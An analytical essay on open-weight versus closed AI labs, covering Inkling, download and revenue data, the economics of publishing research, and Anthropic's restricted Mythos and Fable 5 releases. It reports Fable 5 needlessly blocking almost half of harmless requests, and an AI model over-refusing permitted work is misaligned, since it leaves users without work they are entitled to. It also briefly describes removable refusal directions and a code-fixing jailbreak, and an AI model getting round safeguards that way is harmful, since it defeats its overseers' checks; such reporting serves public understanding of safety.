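The hospital would still need a lot of computing power to run a model as large as Inkling. A smaller model would be cheaper but less capable. The hospital would also become responsible for security and for checking that fine-tuning had not weakened the model's safeguards.

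The hospital's model would also lose value as better models appeared. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a frontier model's share of revenue falls by 96 per cent in a year. The capability that a developer carries into its next models loses value much more slowly, by roughly 40 to 50 per cent a year. The hospital doesn't get that capability by downloading a model, so it stays with the developer.

These figures measure market share, and a model that loses customers elsewhere can still be useful to its owner. How quickly a model ages also depends on the task. A frontier model's share among programmers halved in about nine weeks, but its share in translation didn't decline at all. The hospital might use an old model to summarise notes for years, but it would find it harder to justify using one for diagnosis if newer models made fewer mistakes.

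To keep up, the hospital would need someone to keep releasing good base models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi points out that training remains expensive even when the resulting model is free. Some open models may depend on closed labs' outputs for training, and Chinese ones may depend on state support. Ownership therefore protects the hospital from losing its current model, but a developer could still keep the next one private.

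### Who downloads and adapts open models

The best evidence on who makes and uses open models comes from Hugging Face. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025 and found that companies' share of downloads had almost halved.

| Who published the model | Share of downloads up to 2022 | Share in 2025 |
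|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Community groups | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 5.4% |

Many of the individuals and community groups were adapting or repackaging companies' models, so the spread of power is less dramatic than it looks. Three groups that mainly convert models to run more efficiently accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads of recent models. Their work is useful and influences which models people can run at home, but they don't decide how the original models are trained. Longpre and colleagues also found that downloads became more concentrated again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models grew popular.

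Qwen is especially popular among people who adapt language models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models. Qwen was the base for 1 per cent of new adaptations in January 2024 and 69 per cent in February 2026, while Meta's share fell from a peak of 44 per cent to 11 per cent. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times and American ones 723 million times. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 180 to 210 more appearing each day.

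Many people customise models, as Thinking Machines hopes, but most of them start from Alibaba's models. Alibaba can't take back the models it has released or stop anyone from changing them, so it has less power than a closed lab with as many users. It can still influence thousands of future models through its choice of training data, or by ending its releases.

One widely repeated figure probably exaggerates how concentrated downloads are. Hugging Face (2026) reported that the 200 most popular models, or 0.01 per cent of the total, received 49.6 per cent of downloads. Longpre and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that report, give the same percentage for the 2,875 models that had each been in the top 200 in at least one week, about 0.3 per cent of the models they studied. Downloads are still very unequal. Friedman found in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About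 Compute Markets* that 100 models received 53.4 per cent of downloads of the top 3,000 models in July 2026.

Downloads are also a crude measure of use. Automated software downloads small models repeatedly, while a hospital that uses a model every day may be counted only once. Half of the downloads in 2025 were of models with 406 million parameters or fewer, less than a two-thousandth of Inkling's size. Many of these models sort or search text, and having one doesn't make anyone much less dependent on a frontier lab.

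### Who earns money from them

Many customers have recently turned to open models, at least on OpenRouter. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models processed about 80 per cent of the text there and earned over 95 per cent of the revenue. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) put the open models' share at about a third by late 2025, with no single model consistently above a quarter of that share. In June 2026 the investor Tunguz reported that open-weight models had reached 69.1 per cent.

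Open models earn a much smaller share of revenue than their share of use because they are cheaper. In Nagle and Yue's data, closed models cost about six times as much, so they earned about 96 per cent of revenue from 80 per cent of use. Assuming the same price difference in June 2026, closed models would have earned about 73 per cent of revenue from 31 per cent of use.

Low revenue is partly a sign that open models are working as their supporters intend. Because any company can run an open model, hosts have to compete on price, and customers keep the savings. On Interconnects, Lambert predicts that closed frontier labs will form an oligopoly like today's cloud companies, while open models will create more value in total but spread it across many businesses. In *What comes next with open models*, also on Interconnects, he suggests that if open models ever surpassed closed ones, AI companies'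 profits would collapse but control over AI would be more stable in the long run.

Customers can leave a closed lab for an open model, but a lower price doesn't always persuade them to. Nagle and Yue found customers paying for closed models when a cheaper open one scored better on tests. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood reports Nagle's explanation that switching is costly for companies and that they worry about reliability, regulation and security. Some also wrongly believe that using an open model makes their data public.

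OpenRouter handles about 1 per cent of the market, and Nagle and Yue's data leaves out chatbot subscriptions and models that people have fine-tuned or run on their own machines, so the imagined hospital would not appear in it. Nobody has good figures on how many organisations own and train a model, as Thinking Machines recommends, or on whether doing so has given them more bargaining power.

Governments have shown clearer interest in independence. According to Hugging Face, South Korea chose five domestic organisations, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, to build competitive models. Three South Korean models were trending on the site at the same time in February 2026. This approach spreads power among countries, but it may strengthen companies that are already large within South Korea.

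### Common limits and bad values

People with different values may still want every AI to observe some limits, such as refusing to help with a poisoning. A regulator can question a few labs about this, but it can't inspect every private copy of a model. Suppose 1,000 owners each have a one in 1,000 chance of training a model that ignores a shared limit (both figures are invented). If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent.

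Whether having many model owners increases risk depends on the harm. If a single unrestricted model could help someone cause a disaster, more owners make the disaster more likely. But if the harm depends on how many people use a faulty model, more owners can reduce it. A sycophantic model in one hospital affects far fewer people than a sycophantic ChatGPT. This protection requires models to fail independently, so it weakens when most of them share a base model. A fault in Qwen, for example, could appear in thousands of models built on it, even if their owners consider those models their own.

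Thinking Machines acknowledges that people who can shape a model deeply can also make it harmful. It quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the useful and harmful sides of technology lie too close together to separate. The company says it is researching ways to make models safer while leaving ownership intact, but its essay doesn't describe a method.

Some bad values would also be hard to notice. The hospital's managers could train its model to recommend early discharge because beds are expensive, and patients would see only advice that sounded medical. With a hosted model, outsiders can at least compare the answers that different hospitals receive. A health regulator could require hospitals to submit their models for testing because it can find and penalise them. It could not enforce this on someone who runs an altered medical model at home and gives advice to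 strangers online.

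## Whether codesign and openness support each other

A lab that releases its model's weights loses contact with some of the users it hoped to learn from. When a hospital runs its own copy of the model, for example, the developer hears about doctors' complaints only if someone passes them on. But openness can help codesign too, because shared research can bring a lab new ideas, staff and customers.

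### Where they help each other

Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes how customers shaped the company's fine-tuning service. The first customers were AI researchers who did not want to manage their own chips, and their demands led the company to work on scheduling and failure recovery. Businesses came later and wanted speed, security and a way to run their finished models. The company also improved Tinker after using it to fine-tune Inkling.

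Some of the methods Thinking Machines shares came from outside the company. Researchers at MIT developed a technique in which expert demonstrations guide a model as it learns from its own answers. On a small Qwen model, it raised accuracy at using tools from 42.9 to 70.6 per cent, compared with 63.2 per cent for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The company turned the technique into a free recipe for Tinker's customers. Another recipe covers models that forecast events. Mantic, a customer since Tinker's launch, described its own forecasting method on Thinking Machines' site in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*.

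The company loses little by sharing these recipes, because anyone who follows one needs somewhere to train a model, and the company sells that service through Tinker. It has less reason to share how it chose Inkling's pre-training data, because that information would mostly help people who build rival models.

Publishing can also attract researchers, as Bostrom argued, but it doesn't always keep them. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* that several employees left Thinking Machines for companies including Meta and OpenAI.

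Products can in principle pay for research that a lab then gives away, but this has probably not happened much at Thinking Machines Lab yet. According to Axios, the company raised $2 billion in 2025 before releasing anything. Tinker had been on sale for only about nine months when Inkling came out, so investors probably paid for most of the research behind Inkling. They will eventually expect the products to earn that money back.

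### Giving away a model to sell a service

Two goods are complements if people want more of one when the other gets cheaper. Cheaper coffee, for example, increases demand for coffee machines. A company can therefore profit by giving one good away and selling the other.

Thinking Machines Lab gives away Inkling and sells fine-tuning. Ghaffary reports that the company does not aim to make money from the model itself. Its revenue comes from Tinker, its fine-tuning service, whose customers include the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. A developer can download and try Inkling for free, then pay to train it on Tinker if it needs to know more about a subject such as bond markets. *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), an entry in TrustList's software directory, lists Tinker's prices for that newer model as $1.50 per million training tokens at the shorter input length and $1.00 per million generated tokens.

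Whether releasing a model's weights is profitable depends on how many users become the lab's customers. In an invented example, a lab that keeps its weights closed has 150 customers, each worth $5,000 a year after costs. If it releases the weights, 10,000 developers try the model and 2 per cent of them want to pay for fine-tuning. If the lab serves all 200, its yearly profit rises from $750,000 to $1 million. But other companies can now offer the same service. If they win a quarter of those customers, the lab earns the same as it would have with closed weights, and if they win half, it earns only $500,000.

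Other companies already compete with Inkling's developer, Thinking Machines Lab, to run the model. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* notes that the common programs for running models supported Inkling from the day it came out. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling (Xhigh) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares four hosts on the same set of tasks. DeepInfra charges $1.26 per task, Thinking Machines Lab $1.35, and Modal $1.99. All three rival hosts finish a task faster than Thinking Machines Lab does. They can also accept thinner margins because they did not pay to train the model.

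This competition is mostly over running the model, which is easier to copy than a good fine-tuning service. It also doesn't affect every model. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists Thinking Machines Lab as the only host of the smaller model.

But a large customer can do the fine-tuning itself. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a product on the free weights of Inkling-Small. Its *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) describes training the model on a few trillion more tokens and then using large-scale reinforcement learning. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 0.9 to 20 per cent. Cognition does not mention using Tinker. At Tinker's list price for Inkling 2 Small, each trillion tokens would cost $1.5 million, so a customer of this size has good reason to run its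 own training.

Cognition first built a larger coding model on the free weights of Kimi K3, as *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) explains, and then built SWE-2 Flash on Inkling-Small. It keeps the weights of SWE-2 Flash private, as Inkling-Small's licence allows. Releasing Inkling-Small's weights thus led to a much better coding model, but Thinking Machines Lab did not get that model's weights.

The business also depends less on Inkling than it may seem. Tinker launched with 14 models from the Qwen and Llama families and has since added more than 20, most of them from other developers. Alibaba's free weights complement Tinker as much as Thinking Machines Lab's own do, and the company pays nothing to develop them. Sacra's *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights*, an analysis for investors, argues that the company has to establish its paid services before open weights become a commodity. If open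 weights do become a commodity, customers will have no special reason to start from Inkling or to fine-tune it with Thinking Machines Lab.

Inkling still has some commercial value as insurance in case Alibaba or Moonshot AI stops releasing weights. But the company could get the same insurance from a closed model that customers fine-tune on its servers, as they did when Inkling 2 Small came out. Axios notes that releasing Inkling does not commit the company to opening later models. Under the complement model, a lab has a good reason to want free models to exist but a weaker reason to keep supplying them itself.

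### What a developer stops seeing

When people run Inkling through DeepInfra or on their own machines, Thinking Machines Lab cannot see what goes wrong. These users are also unlikely to be typical. Cognition says that enterprises and governments with sensitive work need to run models on infrastructure they control. A lab could therefore see the problems hobbyists have with its model but miss the ones that arise in hospitals.

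This can mislead a lab as well as leave it with less data. Suppose a lab hosts 10,000 conversations a day, 1,000 of them from hospitals, and a serious fault appears in one in 100 hospital conversations but one in 1,000 of the others (these figures are also invented). The lab sees about 19 faults a day, a rate of 0.19 per cent. After it releases the weights, the hospitals move to private copies, and the lab sees about 9 faults in 9,000 conversations, or 0.1 per cent. Its measured rate has fallen by almost half, although the model has not changed.

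Even on Tinker, Thinking Machines limits what it learns by promising that customers own their content and that "we never train on it". Customers with valuable data would be unlikely to use the service without this promise, but it prevents the company from training Inkling on the most direct record of what its customers need. The company says it instead learns from feature requests, public projects and its own work with Tinker. This still counts as codesign, though it gives the company much less detail about users' needs than OpenAI gets from ChatGPT conversations.

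Open weights also produce some feedback that hosted use would not. Cognition's results showed that more training could make Inkling-Small far better at coding, which its developer could hardly have learned from complaints. The developer didn't have to pay for the experiment. But Cognition decided what to reveal, and it published on 4 November 2026, the day before Inkling 2 Small came out, which was too late to influence that model.

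### The economics of publishing

A lab that learns something from its product still has to decide whether to tell anyone. Call its own gain from publishing B. This includes new recruits, a better reputation, outside improvements and more demand for its services. Call the profit it loses because rivals use the result L. Publishing pays if

B − L > 0

Everyone else, including those rivals, gains an amount S. Publishing benefits society as a whole if

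B − L + S > 0

A lab deciding whether to publish a result ignores the public gain because nobody pays the lab for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing would bring the lab $2 million in benefits and $5 million in losses, and bring everyone else $20 million in benefits. The lab would lose $3 million overall by publishing, so it keeps the result secret, and society, including the lab, misses a net gain of $17 million. Ignoring the effects on others can also make a lab publish too much. If publishing brought the lab $5 million in benefits and $2 million in losses but helped criminals do $10 million of damage, the lab would gain $3 million while society, including the lab, lost $7 million.

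Managers who care about the public can publish research at a loss. Thinking Machines Lab's founding statement suggests that its founders care, but they would be spending investors' money, and a company facing close competitors may not be able to afford to do this often.

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, studied how companies respond to this problem. In their model, a company chooses how much research to do and rivals can learn from it. The company keeps adding research until, for the last unit,

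saving on its own inventions = cost of the research + profit lost to rivals

This model, too, leaves out gains to the public. It predicts that a company will usually do more research if it can use the results itself, and less if rivals can use them.

To test this, Arora and colleagues collected about 800,000 scientific papers by employees of publicly traded American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. They matched the papers to patents, which often cite the research behind an invention. They took a citation in the company's own patents as a sign that it had used the research, and a citation in another company's patents as a sign that the knowledge had spread. They gave citations by other companies more weight the more the two companies' businesses overlapped.

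Arora and colleagues found that companies published more after their own patents had cited their research and less after rivals' patents had. Their stock market value followed the same pattern. For a rival whose business overlaps with the company's by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average in the data, they estimate that about 0.64 citations from the company's own patents offset the effect of one from the rival's. By the same arithmetic, it would take about two to offset a citation from a rival in exactly the same business. AI labs that sell similar chatbots to the same customers are probably closer to full overlap than to the average.

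A promising field could distort these results by attracting both a company and its rivals. Arora and colleagues therefore also used differences in tax credits for research, which affect how much rivals invent without making a field more promising. The estimated harm from rivals' use was larger with this method. Arora and colleagues still do not claim to have proved cause and effect.

Rivals' use of company research has also grown. According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), patents were about as likely to cite a company's own research as a rival's in 1990, but by 2015 citations to rivals' research were twice as common. Arora and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why companies have shifted their spending from research towards development.

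They found that a company's papers received an average of 1.1 citations from other companies' patents if the company's own patents also cited them, compared with 0.1 if they didn't. The research most useful for a company's products therefore also tends to be the most useful to other companies. Many of those companies sell different things, so not all of this use harms the company that published the research. But a lab that chooses research problems to suit its product will tend to produce results that help its competitors if it publishes them.

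Cognition's account of SWE-2 Flash fits this pattern. The company explains how it compared mixtures of training data but identifies the mixtures in its charts only by number. It credits most of the gains from reinforcement learning to better and more varied tasks but describes them only in general terms. A reader can learn the method but would have to rediscover the parts that took the most work.

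The evidence from manufacturers applies imperfectly to AI labs. In the model, rivals have access to any research a company does, so the company protects itself by doing less research. An AI lab can use its research without publishing it, so it would respond to rivals by publishing less and would not need to cut its research.

The benefits of publishing may be larger in AI, where a few researchers can make a great difference and many of them want to publish. Arora and colleagues considered this kind of benefit, reasoning that if publishing mainly improved a firm's reputation, citations by rivals would be associated with higher profits. They found that these citations were instead associated with lower market value.

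Rivals may also gain less from a paper than a lab fears. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that companies responded little or not at all to advances in abstract knowledge alone, but that people trained at universities did help companies innovate. If AI is similar, a lab loses more when a researcher leaves for a competitor than when that researcher publishes. But Thinking Machines Lab drew on DeepSeek's published design when it developed Inkling, so a capable rival can make use of a detailed paper.

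### Ways to share what a product teaches

A lab can learn from how people use a hosted model before it releases the weights, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Inkling 2 Small. While the weights were closed, customers could fine-tune the model on Tinker but could not download their versions. This let the lab keep seeing how the model was used, but it also delayed the benefits of open weights. Anything the lab learns after the release can improve only the next model or the copies of people who choose to update.

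Labs can publish aggregate statistics instead of conversations, as OpenAI did in its study of deployment simulation, so that outsiders can learn from the results without reading users' messages. But outsiders then cannot check the classifications, look for faults that OpenAI did not count, or train a model on the conversations. Companies that host open models could publish similar statistics, and OpenRouter's data has already shown which models its customers use and for what. These statistics would still leave out everyone who runs a private copy, and a count of coding requests does not show whether the code worked.

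Some users will donate their conversations, as WildChat's contributors did. Developers of open models could add a button that lets people send them a failed conversation from a private copy. However, people are least likely to donate the conversations that matter most, such as those about an illness or a company's finances. Donated conversations also become less useful as they age, and WildChat's are already a poor guide to how agents behave.

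A lab could delay publishing its findings until they are worth less to rivals. OpenAI published its deployment study in June 2026, three months after the last release it covered, although the delay may just have been the time it took to write. In the earlier example, the loss to rivals (L) was $5 million and the lab's own gain (B) was $2 million. If the loss halved every year and the gain stayed the same, the lab would be willing to publish after about 16 months. In practice the gain would fall too, because researchers get less credit for a result that somebody else has already announced.

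Delaying publication works best for lessons about one model, because a model loses its customers much faster than the capability behind it loses value, as Zhang and colleagues found. A lab could therefore describe an old model's faults within months but might want to guard a training method for years. A long delay can defeat the purpose of sharing safety lessons, because a warning about sycophancy, for example, is of little use to labs that have already released sycophantic models.

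A lab can give vetted researchers access that it denies to the public. Four organisations tested Inkling before its release. Thinking Machines also proposes letting vetted researchers examine the internal workings of models whose weights are still closed. Cognition says it is building a programme to share SWE-2 Flash's weights with trusted companies and research labs. It does not want to publish them yet because its training raised the model's score on a test of exploiting software flaws from 11.3 to 34.8 per cent.

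These arrangements give outsiders access to models, but codesign produces evidence about how people use them. Strauss and colleagues' proposal to give verified academics samples of deployment data would come closer to sharing that evidence. A lab would have to trust the academics with its users' confidential information as well as its own, and the academics would need the right to publish findings that embarrass the lab.

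Vetting also excludes people whom nobody thought to invite, which could prevent important discoveries. Thinking Machines itself gives the best example. Researchers found that a model's refusals can depend on a single direction in its internal activity, which anyone with the weights can remove, and that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The company says we know how shallow these safeguards are only because researchers could study open weights directly.

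## How closed frontier labs compare

Closed labs practise codesign too. OpenAI forecasts a new model's faults from conversations with earlier models, Anthropic worked to reduce Claude 2.1's needless refusals before it released Claude 3, and Google builds its Gemini models into products such as Search. They mostly withhold their models' weights, training data and training methods.

Closed frontier labs withhold model weights and technical details partly to prevent misuse. They also worry that technical details could help attackers, and that rivals could copy methods that cost a great deal to develop. They say hosting a model lets them watch for misuse, withdraw the model if something goes wrong, and give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic's releases between April and July 2026 tested each of these claims.

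### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. About 50 organisations that maintain important software got access through Project Glasswing, on condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, including previously unreported flaws. Defenders could use this ability to repair software, but Anthropic expected wide release to speed up attacks, so it offered the model to defenders first.

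Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers dangers such as biological weapons and models that act against their developers' intentions, did not require the company to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the model remained low, and stated that its decision to restrict it did not come from the policy. The restriction therefore depended on the judgement of the company's leaders, who could have decided against it without breaking the policy.

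Anthropic's staff had the model well before its partners did. After a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage internal systems, the company made an early version widely available to staff on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. It found some problems in its safety processes only after staff had used the model, so even a lab that withholds a model from the public can learn from its use.

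### How large the advance was

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos' cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit, which is code that uses a known flaw to break in.

Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index of skill at exploits and compared each new model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people saw little difference between the two models because they tested an early version of Mythos Preview or used tests on which both scored close to the maximum. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a step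 up in a field that was already improving quickly.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so partners were also searching much harder. As an invented example, if a company found 100 flaws by spending $1 million on an older model and 300 by spending $3 million on Mythos Preview, the new model would have found no more flaws per dollar.

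Results from curl, a widely used program for moving data over the internet, suggest that older models were already good at finding flaws in software. Curl's maintainers had reportedly checked it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. The new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview probably helped defenders mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. The model's clearest advance was in writing exploits. Defenders can use exploits to confirm that flaws are real, but attackers need them, so Epoch's review gives some support to Anthropic's caution.

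### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, and that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing them. If the partners could repair 500 a week (an invented figure), 10,000 would take 20 weeks. Anthropic released a public model of the same class nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Defenders still had an advantage after that release, but only as long as the public model's safeguards held.

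Anthropic added about 150 organisations as partners in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people, so repairs by a few partners can protect very many users. But the company expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced tools. A hospital could not use Mythos Preview to check its own old software unless Anthropic had chosen the hospital as a partner.

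Simon Willison, a software developer who was not among the trusted partners, called giving them extra time a reasonable trade-off. Restricted access can still fail. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that Anthropic was investigating a report that unauthorised users had accessed the model on the day of the announcement.

Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months of June. Lambert considers GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model to reach that level, and it was out before October. If he is right, defenders outside the programme had less time than Anthropic expected.

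### Fable 5 and the power to withdraw a model

Anthropic launched its public model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to a small group of defenders with some safeguards lifted. When a Fable 5 user makes a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

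The system does the same with some requests that could help someone distil the model. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of training cheaper models on Claude's outputs on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Critics reply that distillation is a standard part of AI development. A distilled copy could spread dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and it could also take Anthropic's customers. Anthropic therefore has both safety and commercial reasons to guard against distillation, and outsiders can't tell which matters more.

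A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that releasing such a model would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. After the launch, it described Fable 5's safeguards as substantially more effective than those of any earlier model, but acknowledged that probably no company could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks (ways of getting around safeguards). It relied on monitoring to catch jailbreaks that succeeded. This may have been a sensible compromise, but it looks like a lower standard than the one Anthropic had set before the launch.

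The safeguards also blocked harmless work. Inkling's model card, which Thinking Machines published in July, compares nine models on the FORTRESS safety test. Fable 5 had the highest score on harmful requests, 96 per cent, but by far the lowest on harmless ones, 55.1 per cent, compared with Inkling's 95.9 per cent. These figures come from a competitor, but Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained about overly broad safeguards. It told Axios that it was being deliberately conservative and expected to redirect fewer harmless requests as testing continued after launch, in effect using codesign to improve the safeguards.

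Monitoring has a drawback for customers too. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so it could study jailbreaks. A company investigating a break-in might refuse to share its logs on those terms, and Hugging Face valued its open-weight model partly because it could keep such data in-house.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

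Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak that consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The order gave no details of the government's concern, so the public had mainly Anthropic's account to judge by. If that account is right, a minor fault was the reason customers went almost three weeks without a model they relied on.

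The episode confirms that a closed lab can withdraw a model. It also shows, as supporters of open weights warn, that customers of a hosted model depend on the developer's government as well as on the developer. No such order could have recalled Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. By 17 July, two days after the model's release, someone had put an independent copy of its files online with no limits on use beyond those in the licence.

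### OpenAI's retreat from openness

When OpenAI launched as a non-profit in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code. In an early description of its mission, written when it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI wrote that it published at leading conferences and released open-source tools.

OpenAI's founders privately expected to become less open. On 2 January 2016, Ilya Sutskever argued in an email to his colleagues that if AI suddenly became far more capable, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person who had enough hardware build an unsafe one. UPI (2024) quotes his view that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as the company got closer to building AI. He thought "open" meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and that sharing would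 help OpenAI recruit in the meantime.

Elon Musk, another founder, replied "Yup", according to emails OpenAI published in March 2024 in response to his lawsuit. OpenAI chose these emails to defend itself, but they are still good evidence that it did not invent the safety argument later to protect ChatGPT, because it had no product to protect in January 2016. They also support Bostrom's worry about a lab that starts open and plans to close later, because researchers who joined OpenAI to share their work may not have known that its leaders expected to share less.

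The need for money soon gave OpenAI another reason for secrecy. The company says its research led it to realise in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing. That July, Sutskever told Musk that AGI might need less than $10 billion in hardware, still an enormous sum for a non-profit. An organisation that must raise that much from investors has good reason to keep secret any methods that could give it an advantage over rivals.

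In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in steps and published the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. This staged release took about nine months, whereas Thinking Machines Lab planned to release the weights of Inkling 2 Small after about a week.

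In March 2023 OpenAI published test results for GPT-4 but withheld its size, training data and training details, citing both competition and safety. Either reason alone would have justified withholding the same information, so outsiders cannot tell which was decisive. In August 2025 the company released gpt-oss, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2, but it kept its strongest models closed. Those models would be the most valuable to rivals and the most useful to criminals.

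### Google, Meta and falling disclosure

Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and rivals built their own language models on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, had made it harder for its researchers to publish, and that it held back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July 2024 that open-source AI was the way forward, but a year later he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open. Meta signed the July 2026 letter supporting open weights, but that letter is about government policy and does not commit its signatories to release anything.

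Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index survey, reports that industry produced over 90 per cent of notable models in 2025 and that the most capable models are now the least transparent. For several of the systems that took the most resources to build, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, developers no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time.

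Missing information can mislead outsiders about progress. Frontier labs have stopped reporting parameter counts, so their models may have grown even though reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years. The computing used for training, which outsiders can estimate, has continued to rise, but labs may have spent the extra computing on longer training rather than larger models.

Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, gets comparable results on several tests, and credits the careful selection and cleaning of its data. Outsiders can check this explanation because Ai2 published the data and methods. On a 2025 mathematics contest, however, the index gives Olmo 3 a score of 78.1 per cent and the other models it compares between 91.3 and 95.7 per cent.

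Open development is still growing. The index counts 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and finds that uploads to Hugging Face have tripled since 2023. So the public can study more models than ever, but it is learning less about how companies build the strongest ones.

### Thinking Machines Lab's record

In February 2025 Thinking Machines Lab said it planned to publish posts, papers and code frequently. The first post on its research blog, *Connectionism*, appeared almost seven months later, on 10 September. The lab published three more by 27 October, and the blog still listed only those four posts in June 2026.

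The posts contain useful technical work. Besides Horace He's post on repeatable outputs, John Schulman's *LoRA Without Regret* examines LoRA, a way to fine-tune a model with less compute by training a small set of added weights. Jeremy Bernstein's post is about keeping a model's weights within certain limits during training, and Kevin Lu's *On-Policy Distillation* describes how a small model can learn from a stronger one's assessment of its answers. Tinker's customers can use LoRA and this kind of distillation, so sharing this knowledge also makes the company's service more attractive.

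The company has also released code. Inkling's model card links to the Tinker Cookbook, a collection of fine-tuning recipes. The company went beyond its original promise by releasing weights, first for Inkling and then for Inkling-Small.

Its promise to share datasets and model specs is harder to believe. Scale AI tested Inkling against the company's model spec, but Inkling's card doesn't include the spec or link directly to it. The card doesn't link to a training dataset either.

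Willison found Inkling's card much shorter than those American labs usually publish, with almost nothing about its data. Anthropic described the data behind Mythos Preview in similarly general terms, but it disclosed much more about safety testing than Inkling's lab did. Its card for Mythos Preview runs to over 240 pages, although the public could not use the model. Outsiders could test Inkling for themselves because its weights are open.

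Some of the company's knowledge has left with its staff. Cofounder Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and cofounders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. If Arora and colleagues' finding about the importance of people applies to AI, rivals may have learned more from these hires than from the four posts, though the hires did not make any of that knowledge public.

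### Seven labs side by side

The table describes each lab's usual practice. Most of them make exceptions for particular models.

| Lab | Products | Published research | Weights | Training data | Ability to withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Tinker and the Inkling models | Blog posts, code and model cards | Open for Inkling and Inkling-Small | Brief description | Hosted copies only |
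| Ai2 | Models and tools, mainly for researchers | Detailed reports, code and training logs | Open | Published | Hosted copies only |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, Codex and an API | Selected papers and system cards | Closed for its strongest models, open for gpt-oss | Mostly private | Yes, except gpt-oss |
| Anthropic | Claude applications and an API | Selected papers and long system cards | Closed | Brief description | Yes |
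| Google DeepMind | Gemini, through Google's products and an API | Many papers, some after a delay | Closed for Gemini, open for the smaller Gemma models | Mostly private | Yes, except Gemma |
| Safe Superintelligence | None by August 2026 | Little or none | None released | Private | No public model to withdraw |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi chatbot and an API | Technical reports | Open for its main Kimi models | Private | Hosted copies only |

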